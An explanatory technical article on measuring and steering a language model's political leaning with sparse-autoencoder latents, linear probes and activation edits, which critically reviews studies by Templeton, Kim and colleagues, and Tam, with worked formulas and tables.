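# Steering a Language Model's Political Leaning with One Sparse-Autoencoder Feature

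## What flipping a political feature means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to lean one way when they answer political questions. Researchers measure a model's leaning on a fixed set of questions by comparing the number of liberal and conservative answers it gives. A user can shift this balance with an instruction in the prompt, and a developer can shift it with more training. A researcher can also shift it without changing the prompt or the trained model, by changing some of the numbers in the model's computation partway through and letting it continue to an answer.

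The strongest claim about such edits is that changing a single internal component can switch a model from liberal answers to conservative ones. *Beyond the Surface* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) makes a version of this claim, crediting "targeted ablation of a core political feature" with shifting a model's reasoning across related topics. Whether a result supports the claim depends on what the component is, how it is changed, and what else must be true for it to be the one responsible.

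### The residual stream and its directions

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe as a communication channel in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's original encoding and everything the earlier layers have added. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. We write $h$ for the residual stream at one token and one layer. Anything added to $h$ stays there for later layers unless one of them deletes it, so a single edit at a middle layer can change the model's output.

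The individual entries of $h$ have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, and the matrices that interact with it to match, would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. Researchers therefore work with directions, which are unit vectors. The dot product $h \cdot w$ measures how far the activation extends along a direction $w$. It can be positive or negative, so one direction can have Republican-sounding text on one side and Democratic-sounding text on the other. A common way to find such a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations.

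*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, starts from two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The superposition hypothesis adds that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost orthogonal. A space of several thousand dimensions has room for only several thousand mutually orthogonal directions, but for vastly more that are almost orthogonal. Because these directions overlap slightly, they interfere with one another. If two have a cosine of 0.1, an activation of 10 along the first shows up as 1 along the second. Templeton and colleagues found the theory useful and were fairly persuaded by it, though they acknowledged that it remained little tested and that concepts might occupy more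 than one dimension.

### From directions to latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the crowded directions without anyone naming them in advance. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form, here with $a$ for the activations and $d_i$ for the dictionary's directions:

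$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{pre}} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$$

The first line is the encoder. For each dictionary entry, or latent, it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, adds a bias, and replaces any negative result with zero. The result is the latent's activation, $a_i$, which measures how strongly the latent is on. The second line is the decoder, where $d_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the direction that latent $i$ adds when it is on. (The formulas further down assume that $d_i$ has length one, which is always possible by moving its scale into $a_i$.) Training minimises the third line, which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activation that pushes most latents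 to zero. Gao and colleagues also describe a variant, TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a study of partisanship inside a language model, uses TopK to expand a residual stream of 4,096 numbers into 32,768 latents, of which 64 are active for any input.

The SAE's reconstruction $\hat{h}$ never matches the activation $h$ perfectly, which leaves an error $e = h - \hat{h}$. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents, fewer than 300 of them active at a typical token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent SAE, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. An experiment meant to isolate the effect of one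 latent should therefore leave $e$ unchanged.

Templeton and colleagues call the dictionary entries "features", and Gao and colleagues call them "latents". "Latent" is the safer term, because the claim of a political switch relies on treating a latent as a feature. A feature is a variable that the language model itself represents and uses. A latent is an entry in a dictionary that someone fitted to the model afterwards, and it is at best a candidate for a feature. Some latents don't qualify even as candidates, since about 65% of those in the 34-million-entry dictionary never activated over a sample of ten million tokens.

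A latent can activate on the right texts and still have little effect on the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored latents from two of Google's Gemma 2 models separately on how well they track the input and how well they control the output. Latents rarely scored high on both. One latent activated reliably on the word "primary", but amplifying it gave no useful steering, and at high strength the model just repeated "school". Another hardly tracked its input, yet amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair. On two example prompts, Templeton and colleagues also found a weak correlation, about 0.12, between a latent's activation and the effect of ablating it.

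### The edits as formulas

To edit a latent, Templeton and colleagues split the residual stream into reconstruction and leftover, set one latent to a chosen value $c$, leave everything else alone, and run the remaining layers on the result. All the terms except the edited one cancel:

$$h' = h + (c - a_i)\,d_i$$

Ablation is the case $c = 0$, which gives $h' = h - a_i d_i$. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses the same formula. Amplification is the case where $c$ exceeds $a_i$. Holding the latent at $c$ regardless of its natural value is called clamping.

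Studies that report amplifying a latent don't all use this recipe, so they may have changed the model in different ways. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) add a fixed multiple of $d_i$ at every token, whether or not the latent was on. Arad and colleagues raise the latent's activation and then pass on only the decoder's output, which drops $e$.

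Removing a direction $w$ needs no SAE:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

Afterwards $h' \cdot w$ is zero, whatever $h \cdot w$ was. This edit resembles ablation and is often called that, but the two differ even when $w$ is the latent's own decoder direction. Suppose $h \cdot d = 3$ while the latent's activation is 2.

| Edit | What it adds to $h$ | Projection on $d$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 3 |
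| Ablate the latent | $-2d$ | 1 |
| Remove the direction | $-3d$ | 0 |
| Clamp the latent to 10 | $+8d$ | 11 |

How can the projection be 3 when the latent is only at 2? Put the decoder equation into the dot product:

$$h \cdot d_i = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(d_j \cdot d_i) + b_{\text{pre}} \cdot d_i + e \cdot d_i$$

The extra 1 can come from the bias, from the leftover, or from other latents whose directions overlap with this one. A second latent with an activation of 5 and a cosine of 0.2 would account for all of it. The encoder also has its own weights, so $a_i$ need not equal the projection on $d_i$. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on steering with SAEs, warns against treating encoder weights as clean feature directions. The penalty in the loss also pulls every activation toward zero, so an SAE trained with this penalty tends to underestimate them.

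The overlap term could matter a lot in the political case. If latents for gun rights, tax cuts and border security all point partly the same way, ablating one leaves the others' contributions in place, while removing the shared direction removes part of each. Evidence that removing a partisan direction changes a model's answers is therefore not evidence that ablating any one latent would.

### Why "flip" is a loose word

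The encoder's ReLU keeps a latent's activation at zero or above, and Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU in their TopK code. At zero, the latent contributes nothing, not the opposite of what it contributes when active. Because a latent, unlike a direction, can't represent opposites with positive and negative values, an SAE may well represent liberal and conservative content with separate latents. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), another study of partisanship in a language model, describes a Republican-leaning latent that activates on attacks on the administration over the tax service, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and a Democratic-leaning one that activates on voting rights and the defence of democracy. It also describes a latent for high-conflict rhetoric from either party, whose thirty strongest examples split 16 to 14 between the parties.

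With a dictionary like that, someone who wants to flip a model from liberal to conservative could ablate the Democratic-leaning latent, amplify the Republican-leaning one, or clamp the Democratic-leaning one below zero. These three experiments might give different results. Clamping below zero is possible because $c$ can be any number in the formula, and a negative value adds a negative multiple of $d_i$. Templeton and colleagues did this with a latent for errors in computer code. When they clamped it to three times its maximum, the model reported an error in correct code. At minus five times the maximum, the model predicted the output of faulty code as though the fault were absent. This is about as close to a flip as a latent gets. But the encoder never produces negative activations, so the SAE's training doesn't determine what a negative value represents. The negative of a liberal latent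 might produce conservative text, apolitical text or gibberish, and one has to run the model to find out which.

Even adding a latent's direction does not always produce more of the behavior its label describes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a latent in a small Qwen model that activated most strongly on "as an AI" disclaimers. The unedited model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Adding a large amount of the latent's direction reduced the rate to zero. At half that amount, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, and only a minority of samples were fully coherent.

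The size of the clamped value also matters. Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp latents outside the range observed on ordinary text to get interesting effects, typically to between minus ten and ten times the observed maximum. At a hundred times the maximum, the model tended to repeat one token indefinitely. They suspected that such large values were needed because they were changing a single latent when several correlated ones would normally be active together. If that is right, the size of the value needed gives some indication of how many latents are normally active together.

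Unlike amplification, ablation has no effect on a latent that is already off, because then $a_i = 0$ and the formula gives $h' = h$. With only 64 of 32,768 latents on, almost every latent is off on almost every input. Ablating a conservative latent cannot change a liberal answer if the latent was off at every token. But a latent that is off at the last token, where the model picks its answer, can be on at earlier tokens in the question, and ablating it there may still change the answer. Guo and colleagues show that a probe applied only to the last token would wrongly predict no effect in such a case.

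### Four tests of one responsible feature

The statement that one feature is responsible for a model's political leaning combines at least four claims, and only some of them may be true of a given feature. Testing each claim requires a stated set of questions and a count of the model's answers before and after the edit.

*Necessity* means that ablating the latent removes the leaning. How closely a latent tracks partisan text is a poor guide to whether it is necessary. In an example that Guo and colleagues chose afterwards as an illustration, a Gemma model completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the latent that their statistical method ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across four pairings of a model with an SAE, forecasts from fitted linear probes had the correct sign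 in only 17–35% of the cases where ablation had an effect.

A latent can pass or fail the necessity test for misleading reasons. If it activates on any political topic, ablating it might flatten the leaning because the model no longer treats the question as political. The latent would then pass without being liberal or conservative. A latent can also fail because others compensate for its absence. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted a fixed amount of each of three nearly orthogonal latents in the Qwen model, one at a time, and the model's recipes and repair instructions remained intact. When they subtracted all three together, the recipes and instructions for changing a tyre turned into placeholder text. This edit is harsher than ablation because it pushes the latents past zero. Still, if ablating each of three latents separately had no effect, that would not show that the model can do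 without all three.

*Sufficiency* means that amplifying the latent produces the leaning where it was absent. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. This proves that the latent can drive such answers, but not that it governs what the model ordinarily says about itself. The same caution applies to a conservative latent amplified that strongly. The count also has to separate conservative answers from refusals and nonsense, because liberal answers can fall without any increase in conservative ones.

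*Specificity* means that little else changes. An off-target effect is any change we would not predict from the latent's label. Finding one requires questions unrelated to politics, and also a comparison, because a large enough push in any direction does damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared their three-latent edit with random directions that distorted the residual stream by the same amount. A detector for placeholder text flagged 7 of 72 outputs under the joint edit and 6 of 2,400 under the random ones, so the damage depended on the direction as well as the size. The random edits still reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. Common automatic checks for broken text, which look for loops and odd lengths, missed even worse losses elsewhere in the same experiments.

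*Uniqueness* means that no other latent or direction does the same. It is the hardest of the four to establish because the researcher must also test rival latents and a probe's direction, using pushes of equal size. The result also depends on the feature basis, the set of directions chosen to describe the activations. Another SAE trained on the same layer yields a different dictionary, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite earlier work that found no basic set of latents that stays the same as the dictionary grows. One political latent in a small dictionary may be several in a large one. A latent that passes the first three tests but fails this one is still useful for steering the model's answers, though there may be many others that work as well.

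## Reading a left-right direction from a model's activations

A probe can find a candidate political direction without editing the activations. If the probe predicts the labels of new examples, the activations contain information about those labels that a weighted sum can extract. Researchers have tried this on American politicians, first with their voting records and then with their tweets.

### Voting records from names alone

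Kim, Evans and Schein's *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) takes its labels from DW-NOMINATE, a method political scientists use to place members of Congress on a left-right scale. The method fits a statistical model to every member's vote on every bill, giving each member a position that predicts their votes. The first dimension of that position runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that this dimension explains 83% of the variation in congressional voting.

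They used the scores of 552 politicians from the 116th Congress (2019–2021). For each one, they asked the model to generate a statement by that politician and started its answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". Only the name differs between prompts, so the probe can only use what the model associates with that name.

Kim and colleagues read the activations from attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. The models have 32 layers with 32 heads each, which makes 1,024 heads and 1,024 separate probes per model. Each probe is a ridge regression, which chooses weights $\theta$ to minimise

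$$\sum_i (y_i - \theta \cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_2^2$$

where $y_i$ is a politician's DW-NOMINATE score and $x_i$ is the head's output for that politician's prompt. The second term keeps the weights small, which matters when there are only 276 training examples. Kim and colleagues trained on half of the politicians, predicted the scores of the other half, and then swapped the halves. They compared predicted and true scores with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two lists put everyone in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

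| Model | Best head | Best 32 heads averaged | Best non-linear probe | News outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.854 | 0.870 | 0.855 | 0.798 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.838 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.861 | 0.885 | 0.872 | 0.720 |

The non-linear probes, which are small neural networks, did about as well as the linear ones, which supports the idea that the information lies along directions. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15, so the heads don't hold enough information to fit just any set of labels. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, so the three models are not three independent tests, but a smaller Gemma model gave a similar pattern.

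The probes' accuracy could reflect memorisation, because DW-NOMINATE scores are public and the models probably saw them in training. Kim and colleagues also applied the 32 best probes, unchanged, to prompts about 400 news outlets, which have no voting record to memorise. The predictions still agreed well with slant ratings from the company Ad Fontes Media (last column of the table), so the probes detect more than memorised scores. Kim and colleagues then ran the probes token by token over essays that the models wrote about issues such as immigration and abortion. The scores moved left on passages about the benefits of immigration and right on passages about its problems, but they offered this as an illustration and left systematic testing for later. None of these results rules out that the probes mostly detect reputation, since many people have written, for example, that Fox News is conservative.

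Across 411 political parties outside the United States, the correlation was 0.531. It was above 0.84 in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, but weak or negative in some other countries. Either the direction is specific to a certain kind of party system, or the model has too little information about many of the parties.

Much of the headline correlation could come from party alone. If the two parties are equal in size and their scores don't overlap, a probe that always recognised the party but ordered the members within each party at random would still get a Spearman correlation of about 0.75. More generally, if the probe separates the parties perfectly, the overall correlation is $0.75 + 0.25r$, where $r$ is the average correlation within a party. The best Llama 2 head scored 0.854, which gives an $r$ of about 0.42. (It would have to be higher if the probe sometimes confuses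 the parties.) We estimated this ourselves because Kim and colleagues do not report correlations within each party. It suggests that the probes detect some ideology beyond party, but mostly detect party.

The probes also worked in many places in the model rather than just one. In Llama 2 the ten best heads scored between 0.837 and 0.854, and many other heads in the middle layers scored around 0.8. Each head has its own direction in its own small space. The heads may all write the same thing into the residual stream, but probing each one separately can't show whether they do.

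### Telling the parties' tweets apart

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Wendy Tam, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, used politicians' tweets instead of their votes. She ran 190,491 tweets that sitting members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023 through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At each of the model's 32 layers, she trained a logistic regression to predict the author's party from $h$, the residual stream at the tweet's last token. Logistic regression computes $w \cdot h + b$, turns the result into a probability, and chooses $w$ and $b$ to make the true labels as probable as possible. The unit vector along $w$ is the partisan direction for that layer.

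Tam reports the quality of each probe as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a cut-off above which a tweet counts as Republican.

In the first five layers the AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70. It rose through the next several layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14, and stayed between 0.92 and 0.945 through the last layer. Probes trained on different subsets of the tweets also agreed from layer 14 on, with cosines near or above 0.90. Tam chose layer 18 for her later experiments because the direction is stable by then and enough layers remain for an edit to have an effect. At that layer the AUC is 0.945 when all the tweets are projected onto the learned direction. The fairer figure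 is the cross-validated AUC of 0.935, for which each probe scores only tweets it did not train on.

When Tam asked the model for the party of a tweet's author, it was right 64.4% of the time. She takes the gap between this accuracy and the probe's AUC as a sign that the model encodes much more about partisanship than its answers show. She also notes that AUC and accuracy measure different things, and that many tweets carry no partisan signal, which lowers accuracy but in her view does not penalise the probe.

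Signal-free tweets can't explain most of the gap, however, because they lower the AUC too. Suppose each party posts the same number of tweets and a share $u$ of them carry no signal. A classifier has to guess on those, so its accuracy is at most $1 - u/2$. Two signal-free tweets are also ranked in random order, so the AUC is at most $1 - u^2/2$. An AUC of 0.935 therefore limits $u$ to at most 0.36, and a classifier that used all the signal in the rest would be right at least 82% of the time. For signal-free tweets alone to lower accuracy to 64.4%, they would have to make up 71% of the tweets, and then no probe could have an AUC above about 0.75.

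So the activations contain information that the model did not use when it answered the question, but that information may not reflect the model's own concept of partisanship. The probe learned from well over a hundred thousand labelled tweets, while the model got a question and no examples. For example, Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, tweets "Happy Festivus" every December, which Tam cites as a tweet without partisan content. If one year's tweet is in the training data and another's is in the test data, a probe can learn to associate Festivus with Republicans and appear to detect partisanship.

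Keeping all of a politician's tweets on the same side of the split would prevent this. Tam does not say that she did so, and with hundreds of tweets per member, a random split would put almost every author on both sides. She also gives no score for a classifier that uses only word counts, which would show how much of the 0.935 one could get without a language model. The low scores in the early layers can't replace that baseline, because the vector at the last token contains little information about the rest of the tweet at those depths, so a probe there has less information than a word count provides.

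### Does a weak mean difference imply several dimensions?

An even simpler way to find a partisan direction is to subtract the average activations of the Democratic tweets from those of the Republican tweets. At layer 18, this mean-difference direction had an AUC of only 0.715. Tam writes that the gap between 0.715 and 0.945 suggests that the partisan representation is multi-dimensional. A representation with several dimensions would be hard to attribute to one feature, which bears on the claim that a single feature is responsible.

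The inference doesn't hold because both figures measure how well a single direction separates the parties, not the number of dimensions involved. If the activations are noisier in some directions than in others, two directions can differ this much even when party affects the activations along only one line.

To see this, let $\delta$ be the difference between the two class means and $\Sigma$ the covariance within each class, which describes how much the activations vary for reasons other than party. If the activations are normally distributed with the same $\Sigma$ for both parties, then reading them along a direction $w$ gives

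$$\mathrm{AUC}(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The numerator is the gap between the parties along $w$ and the denominator is the noise in comparing two tweets.

Now take an activation with just two coordinates. The class means differ by $\delta = (2, 1)$, and the variances are 16 for the first coordinate and 0.25 for the second, with no correlation between them. The first coordinate might vary mainly with the topic of the tweet, for instance. The mean-difference direction is $(2, 1)$ itself:

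$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{5}{\sqrt{2 \times 64.25}}\right) = \Phi(0.44) \approx 0.67$$

The best direction divides each coordinate's gap by its variance, which gives $\Sigma^{-1}\delta = (0.125, 4)$:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{4.25}{\sqrt{2 \times 4.25}}\right) = \Phi(1.46) \approx 0.93$$

| Direction | Gap between the parties | Standard deviation within a party | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
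| First coordinate | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.64 |
| Second coordinate | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Mean difference | 2.24 | 3.58 | 0.67 |
| Best direction | 1.06 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

The mean-difference direction has the widest gap between the parties, but it gives substantial weight to the noisy coordinate, and the noise obscures the gap. The best direction gives that coordinate almost no weight. The result is close to Tam's pair of numbers, and there is only one partisan dimension by construction, because changing the party only shifts the distribution of activations by $(2, 1)$.

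People who work on probes would expect this. Marks and Tegmark address the same issue for true and false statements in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They use the mean difference as a probe and, when they know the covariance, use it to correct the probe. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that logistic regression can separate two classes better than the line between their means, because it fits all the training activations and not only the two means.

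Tam's partisan representation may still have several dimensions, but the gap isn't evidence that it does. Deleting the probe's direction and training a second probe on what remains wouldn't settle the question either. In our example, the second probe would still reach an AUC of about 0.64, even though there is no second dimension. Labeling each issue separately would be more informative. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single political axis can confound different concepts, and they study several political dimensions instead.

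In the example, two directions could be called the partisan one. Party moves the activation along $(2, 1)$, but the best direction for reading party is $(0.125, 4)$, about 62 degrees away. So a good direction for reading may not be a good direction for editing. Marks and Tegmark found that mean-difference probes classified true and false statements about as accurately as logistic regression, and that the mean-difference directions had more influence on the model's output. In Tam's data the mean difference classifies far worse, so it isn't clear that it would also be the better direction for editing there.

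### What the direction might be tracking

A probe learns whatever separates the labels. If Democrats tweet more about voting rights and Republicans more about the border, the probe can do well by detecting the topic rather than the opinion. Matched pairs of texts reduce this problem because, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever the two texts share. A left-wing and a right-wing statement about the same gun law share a topic, so the difference between their activations has more to do with stance. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* uses such pairs for two of its three methods. Congressional tweets don't come in pairs, so differences in topic between the parties remain in the direction.

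The direction also picks up writing style. In *The Neutral Mask*, her follow-up study, Tam gave the same model 84 prompts on subjects from abortion to cooking a steak and scored them along the direction she had learned from the tweets. Republican tweets had averaged 0.080, with a standard deviation of 0.097, and Democratic tweets −0.086. The 84 prompts averaged 0.169, almost one standard deviation above the average Republican tweet. The model's completions were balanced, even though a literal reading of that score would make it more Republican than most Republicans in Congress. Tam traced part of the excess to formal, structured writing, which was more common among the Republican tweets. The score measures how much an activation resembles those of Republican members' tweets, and the resemblance may have nothing to do with politics.

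A direction, like a latent, can track its label without affecting the output, so only an edit can show whether the model uses it. In Llama 2, for instance, one of the ten most predictive heads is in layer 26. But when Kim and colleagues edited heads from layer 22 onward, the slant of the model's essays hardly changed, while edits to earlier layers did change it. Zhang's *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* likewise starts from the observation that it is unclear how these representations contribute to the model's decisions.

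### Directions under a persona

A partisan direction is more useful if it means the same thing in every conversation, but Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) give some reason to doubt that it does in *Persona Perspectives*. They worked mainly with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the model Tam used, and told it to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. Under each instruction, they built a liberal-conservative direction and a good-bad direction from differences between opposed words. They then measured where 9,493 common words fell along each direction.

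With no instruction, a word's position on the liberal-conservative direction was almost uncorrelated with its position on the good-bad direction (0.02). Under the liberal persona, words nearer the liberal end also tended to be nearer "good" (a correlation of 0.75), while under the conservative persona, words nearer the conservative end did (0.79). The liberal-conservative direction's relations to the other directions changed more than those of any of the 32 others. Under a persona, a partisan score may therefore partly reflect how favorably the persona treats the subject of the text.

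Each persona had its own directions, so we can't tell from the correlations whether a direction learned once and held fixed would keep working. To test this, Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes for truth and morality without a persona, then applied them under both the liberal and conservative personas. The probes mostly stayed accurate on ordinary statements, but their readings of controversial ones changed with the persona. Depending on the type of probe, the median probability that a conservative moral stance was acceptable was between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona and between 67% and 97% under the conservative one.

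They did not run this test on a fixed partisan probe. Kim and colleagues' probes may be less affected by the problem, because they already prompt the model to speak for hundreds of different politicians, and a direction has to work across all of them to predict well. Tam's direction comes from tweets that the model processes without adopting a persona. A persona's effects appear about halfway through the network, and layer 18 of 32 is just past that point.

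## Steering along one direction in the activations

Researchers test whether a model uses a partisan direction by pushing its activations along that direction and checking whether the answers change. Many latents overlap with that direction, so researchers can't tell from a change in the answers which latents matter.

### Tam's edits at layer 18

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam edited the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along the partisan direction $w$ at layer 18, where the direction is already stable and later layers can still act on the edit. In some runs she removed $w$, and in others she added a multiple of it, with negative multiples meant to push the model left and positive ones right. The strengths ranged from 0.15 to 0.3.

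Tam describes what these strengths scale in two ways. By one description the push is proportional to the activation's existing projection on $w$, and by the other it is 15–30% of the length of the whole activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h \cdot w)\,w \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,w$$

These are very different edits. Under the first formula, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 makes the projection 20% larger and keeps its sign, so a "rightward" push would move a Democratic-looking activation further left. An $\alpha$ of −0.2 would only shrink the projection, and ablation ($\alpha = -1$) would change the activation more than any of the amplifications.

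The second formula fits Tam's labels better because it gives each sign a fixed political meaning. It also adds 20% of the activation's length, about 13 times the component that a vector with 4,096 entries typically has along a random direction (about 1/64 of its length). Unless the activation has an unusually large component along the partisan direction, her amplifications were much bigger edits than her ablations, so we should expect them to have bigger effects.

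Tam ran the edits on 150 sentence openings about contested issues such as health care, taxes and affirmative action. Each opening could plausibly continue in either party's direction. She shows five, and the table gives the position each completion takes.

| Opening | Strength | Direction removed | Pushed left | Pushed right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | 0.15 | against | in favour | against |
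| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | 0.2 | benefits and costs | in favour | against |
| Repealing Obamacare would | 0.2 | against repeal | against repeal | against repeal |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | 0.2 | against packing | against packing | blames Trump, then calls a larger court constitutional |
| Bernie Sanders represents | 0.3 | plain biography | praise | "the radical left", but a moderate in Vermont |

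She sorts the changes into three patterns. The first is a reversal of stance, as in the completions on Medicare for All and the minimum wage. On the minimum wage, the model cites an Economic Policy Institute study that finds gains for about 41 million workers when pushed left, and a study by the libertarian Cato Institute that finds a cost of $1,200 per family when pushed right.

The second pattern is a change of register, where the style changes but the position stays the same. In her Obamacare example, the leftward completion quotes the Democratic senator Harry Reid and the rightward one lists medical associations, but both oppose repeal. This fails to flip the model's political leaning, though the change of style may be interesting. The court example is worse because the stance, if it moved at all, moved the wrong way. Adding justices was mainly a Democratic proposal, yet the leftward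 completion has Barack Obama calling it a threat to democracy, while the rightward one partly defends it.

The third pattern is that the model invents statements and attributes them to real people. When steered right on Medicare for All, it produced a quotation about a tax increase of 20–30% and attributed it to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks. Across the 150 prompts, steering left produced invented statements from Anthony Fauci and Rochelle Walensky, among others, and steering right produced some from the television doctor Marc Siegel. Tam could find no source for the statements. She argues that the direction contains enough information to match real speakers to the correct political side.

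The direction may well influence which speaker the model picks, but steering may not be why it invents a source. When Tam removed the direction from the court prompt, the model made up a byline for the law professor Jonathan Turley, complete with date and time. A small model asked to continue a sentence opening may often invent a source. The displayed examples don't include the model's unedited completions, so we can't tell how much the edits changed.

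Tam calls the changes systematic and predictable, but she doesn't report how many of the 150 completions changed position or how many moved the expected way. She also doesn't report a comparison with pushes of equal size along random directions. Her five examples show that the edit can produce opposite positions on the same issue, but we can't tell from them how often it does, or how much of the effect depends on this particular direction.

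*Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) includes the missing kind of control. It scaled up a set of internal vectors selected for their relevance to party preference and measured the model's raw scores for party names. On 1,280 pairs of a persona and a non-political question, such as which ice cream flavour it would order, the scaling raised those scores significantly. Random vectors of equal magnitude had no significant effect. The paper takes this as evidence that the vectors encode party, which is reasonable, but by the standard of specificity, making party names more likely in answers to non-political questions is an off-target effect.

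Tam also tried five prompts with no explicit political content, all at a strength of 0.15. Asked where to move in the United States, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left and cheaper cities such as Omaha and Tulsa when pushed right. Its answer about the American Dream mentioned the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates when pushed left and a conservative radio show when pushed right. She reports that answers about cars and home energy were unaffected, and concludes that the direction selectively affects culturally loaded topics.

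The examples support this only in part. The two energy answers are nearly identical, but the leftward car answer is a Honda CR-V, while the rightward one is a list headed by a Tesla and a Toyota Prius. The rightward completion on the biggest challenge facing young people is about affordable housing and jobs that pay a living wage, an answer most readers would place on the left.

### Why ablation leaves a lean

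Removing the direction turned the Sanders completion into plain biography, but the Medicare completion still sounds conservative. Tam says that the Obamacare and court prompts still produce a left-leaning framing, although the court completion she shows calls court packing a disaster for American democracy.

She offers three explanations, which could all be true. The model may have a leftward lean from its training data or from the people who rated its answers during alignment training, and that lean may be spread throughout the weights instead of lying along one axis. Partisanship may also occupy several dimensions, and the edit removes only one. Or the later layers may rebuild the signal from information the edit left in place.

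A leftward lean in the weights can't explain why the Medicare completion came out conservative. That result is even harder to explain if the prompt resembled the 84 prompts in *The Neutral Mask*, because nearly all of those scored on the Republican side of the same direction, so setting the projection to zero would push the model slightly to the left.

A lean can also remain even if the model has only one partisan dimension. In the two-coordinate example from the previous section, party shifted the activations along a single line, but the best direction for reading party was about 62 degrees away from that line. Removing the reading direction leaves 88% of the distance between the party averages. The third explanation is the easiest to test, by running the later layers' probes on the edited model to see whether they can distinguish the parties again. Tam concludes that her ablation weakens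 partisan content but does not guarantee neutrality.

### Essays steered through many attention heads

Kim and colleagues measured their edits more systematically. They used the probes that they had trained on politicians' voting scores, and at every generated token they changed the output $x$ of each of the $K$ most predictive attention heads:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the head's vector of probe weights and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations. Since $\theta$ doesn't have length one, an $\alpha$ of 30 does not mean thirty standard deviations. $K$ ranged from 16 to 96, so each edit shifted activations along that many directions, each in a different head. Success would show that what the probes detect influences the text, but it couldn't isolate the effect of any one direction.

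Kim and colleagues had three models continue "Regarding [issue], I believe that" for nine issues. They generated one essay for each combination of model, issue, six values of $K$ and seven values of $\alpha$ from −30 to 30, for a total of 1,134. Ten people, balanced between the parties, rated a sample on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with theirs (an intraclass correlation of 0.91), so Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate the rest.

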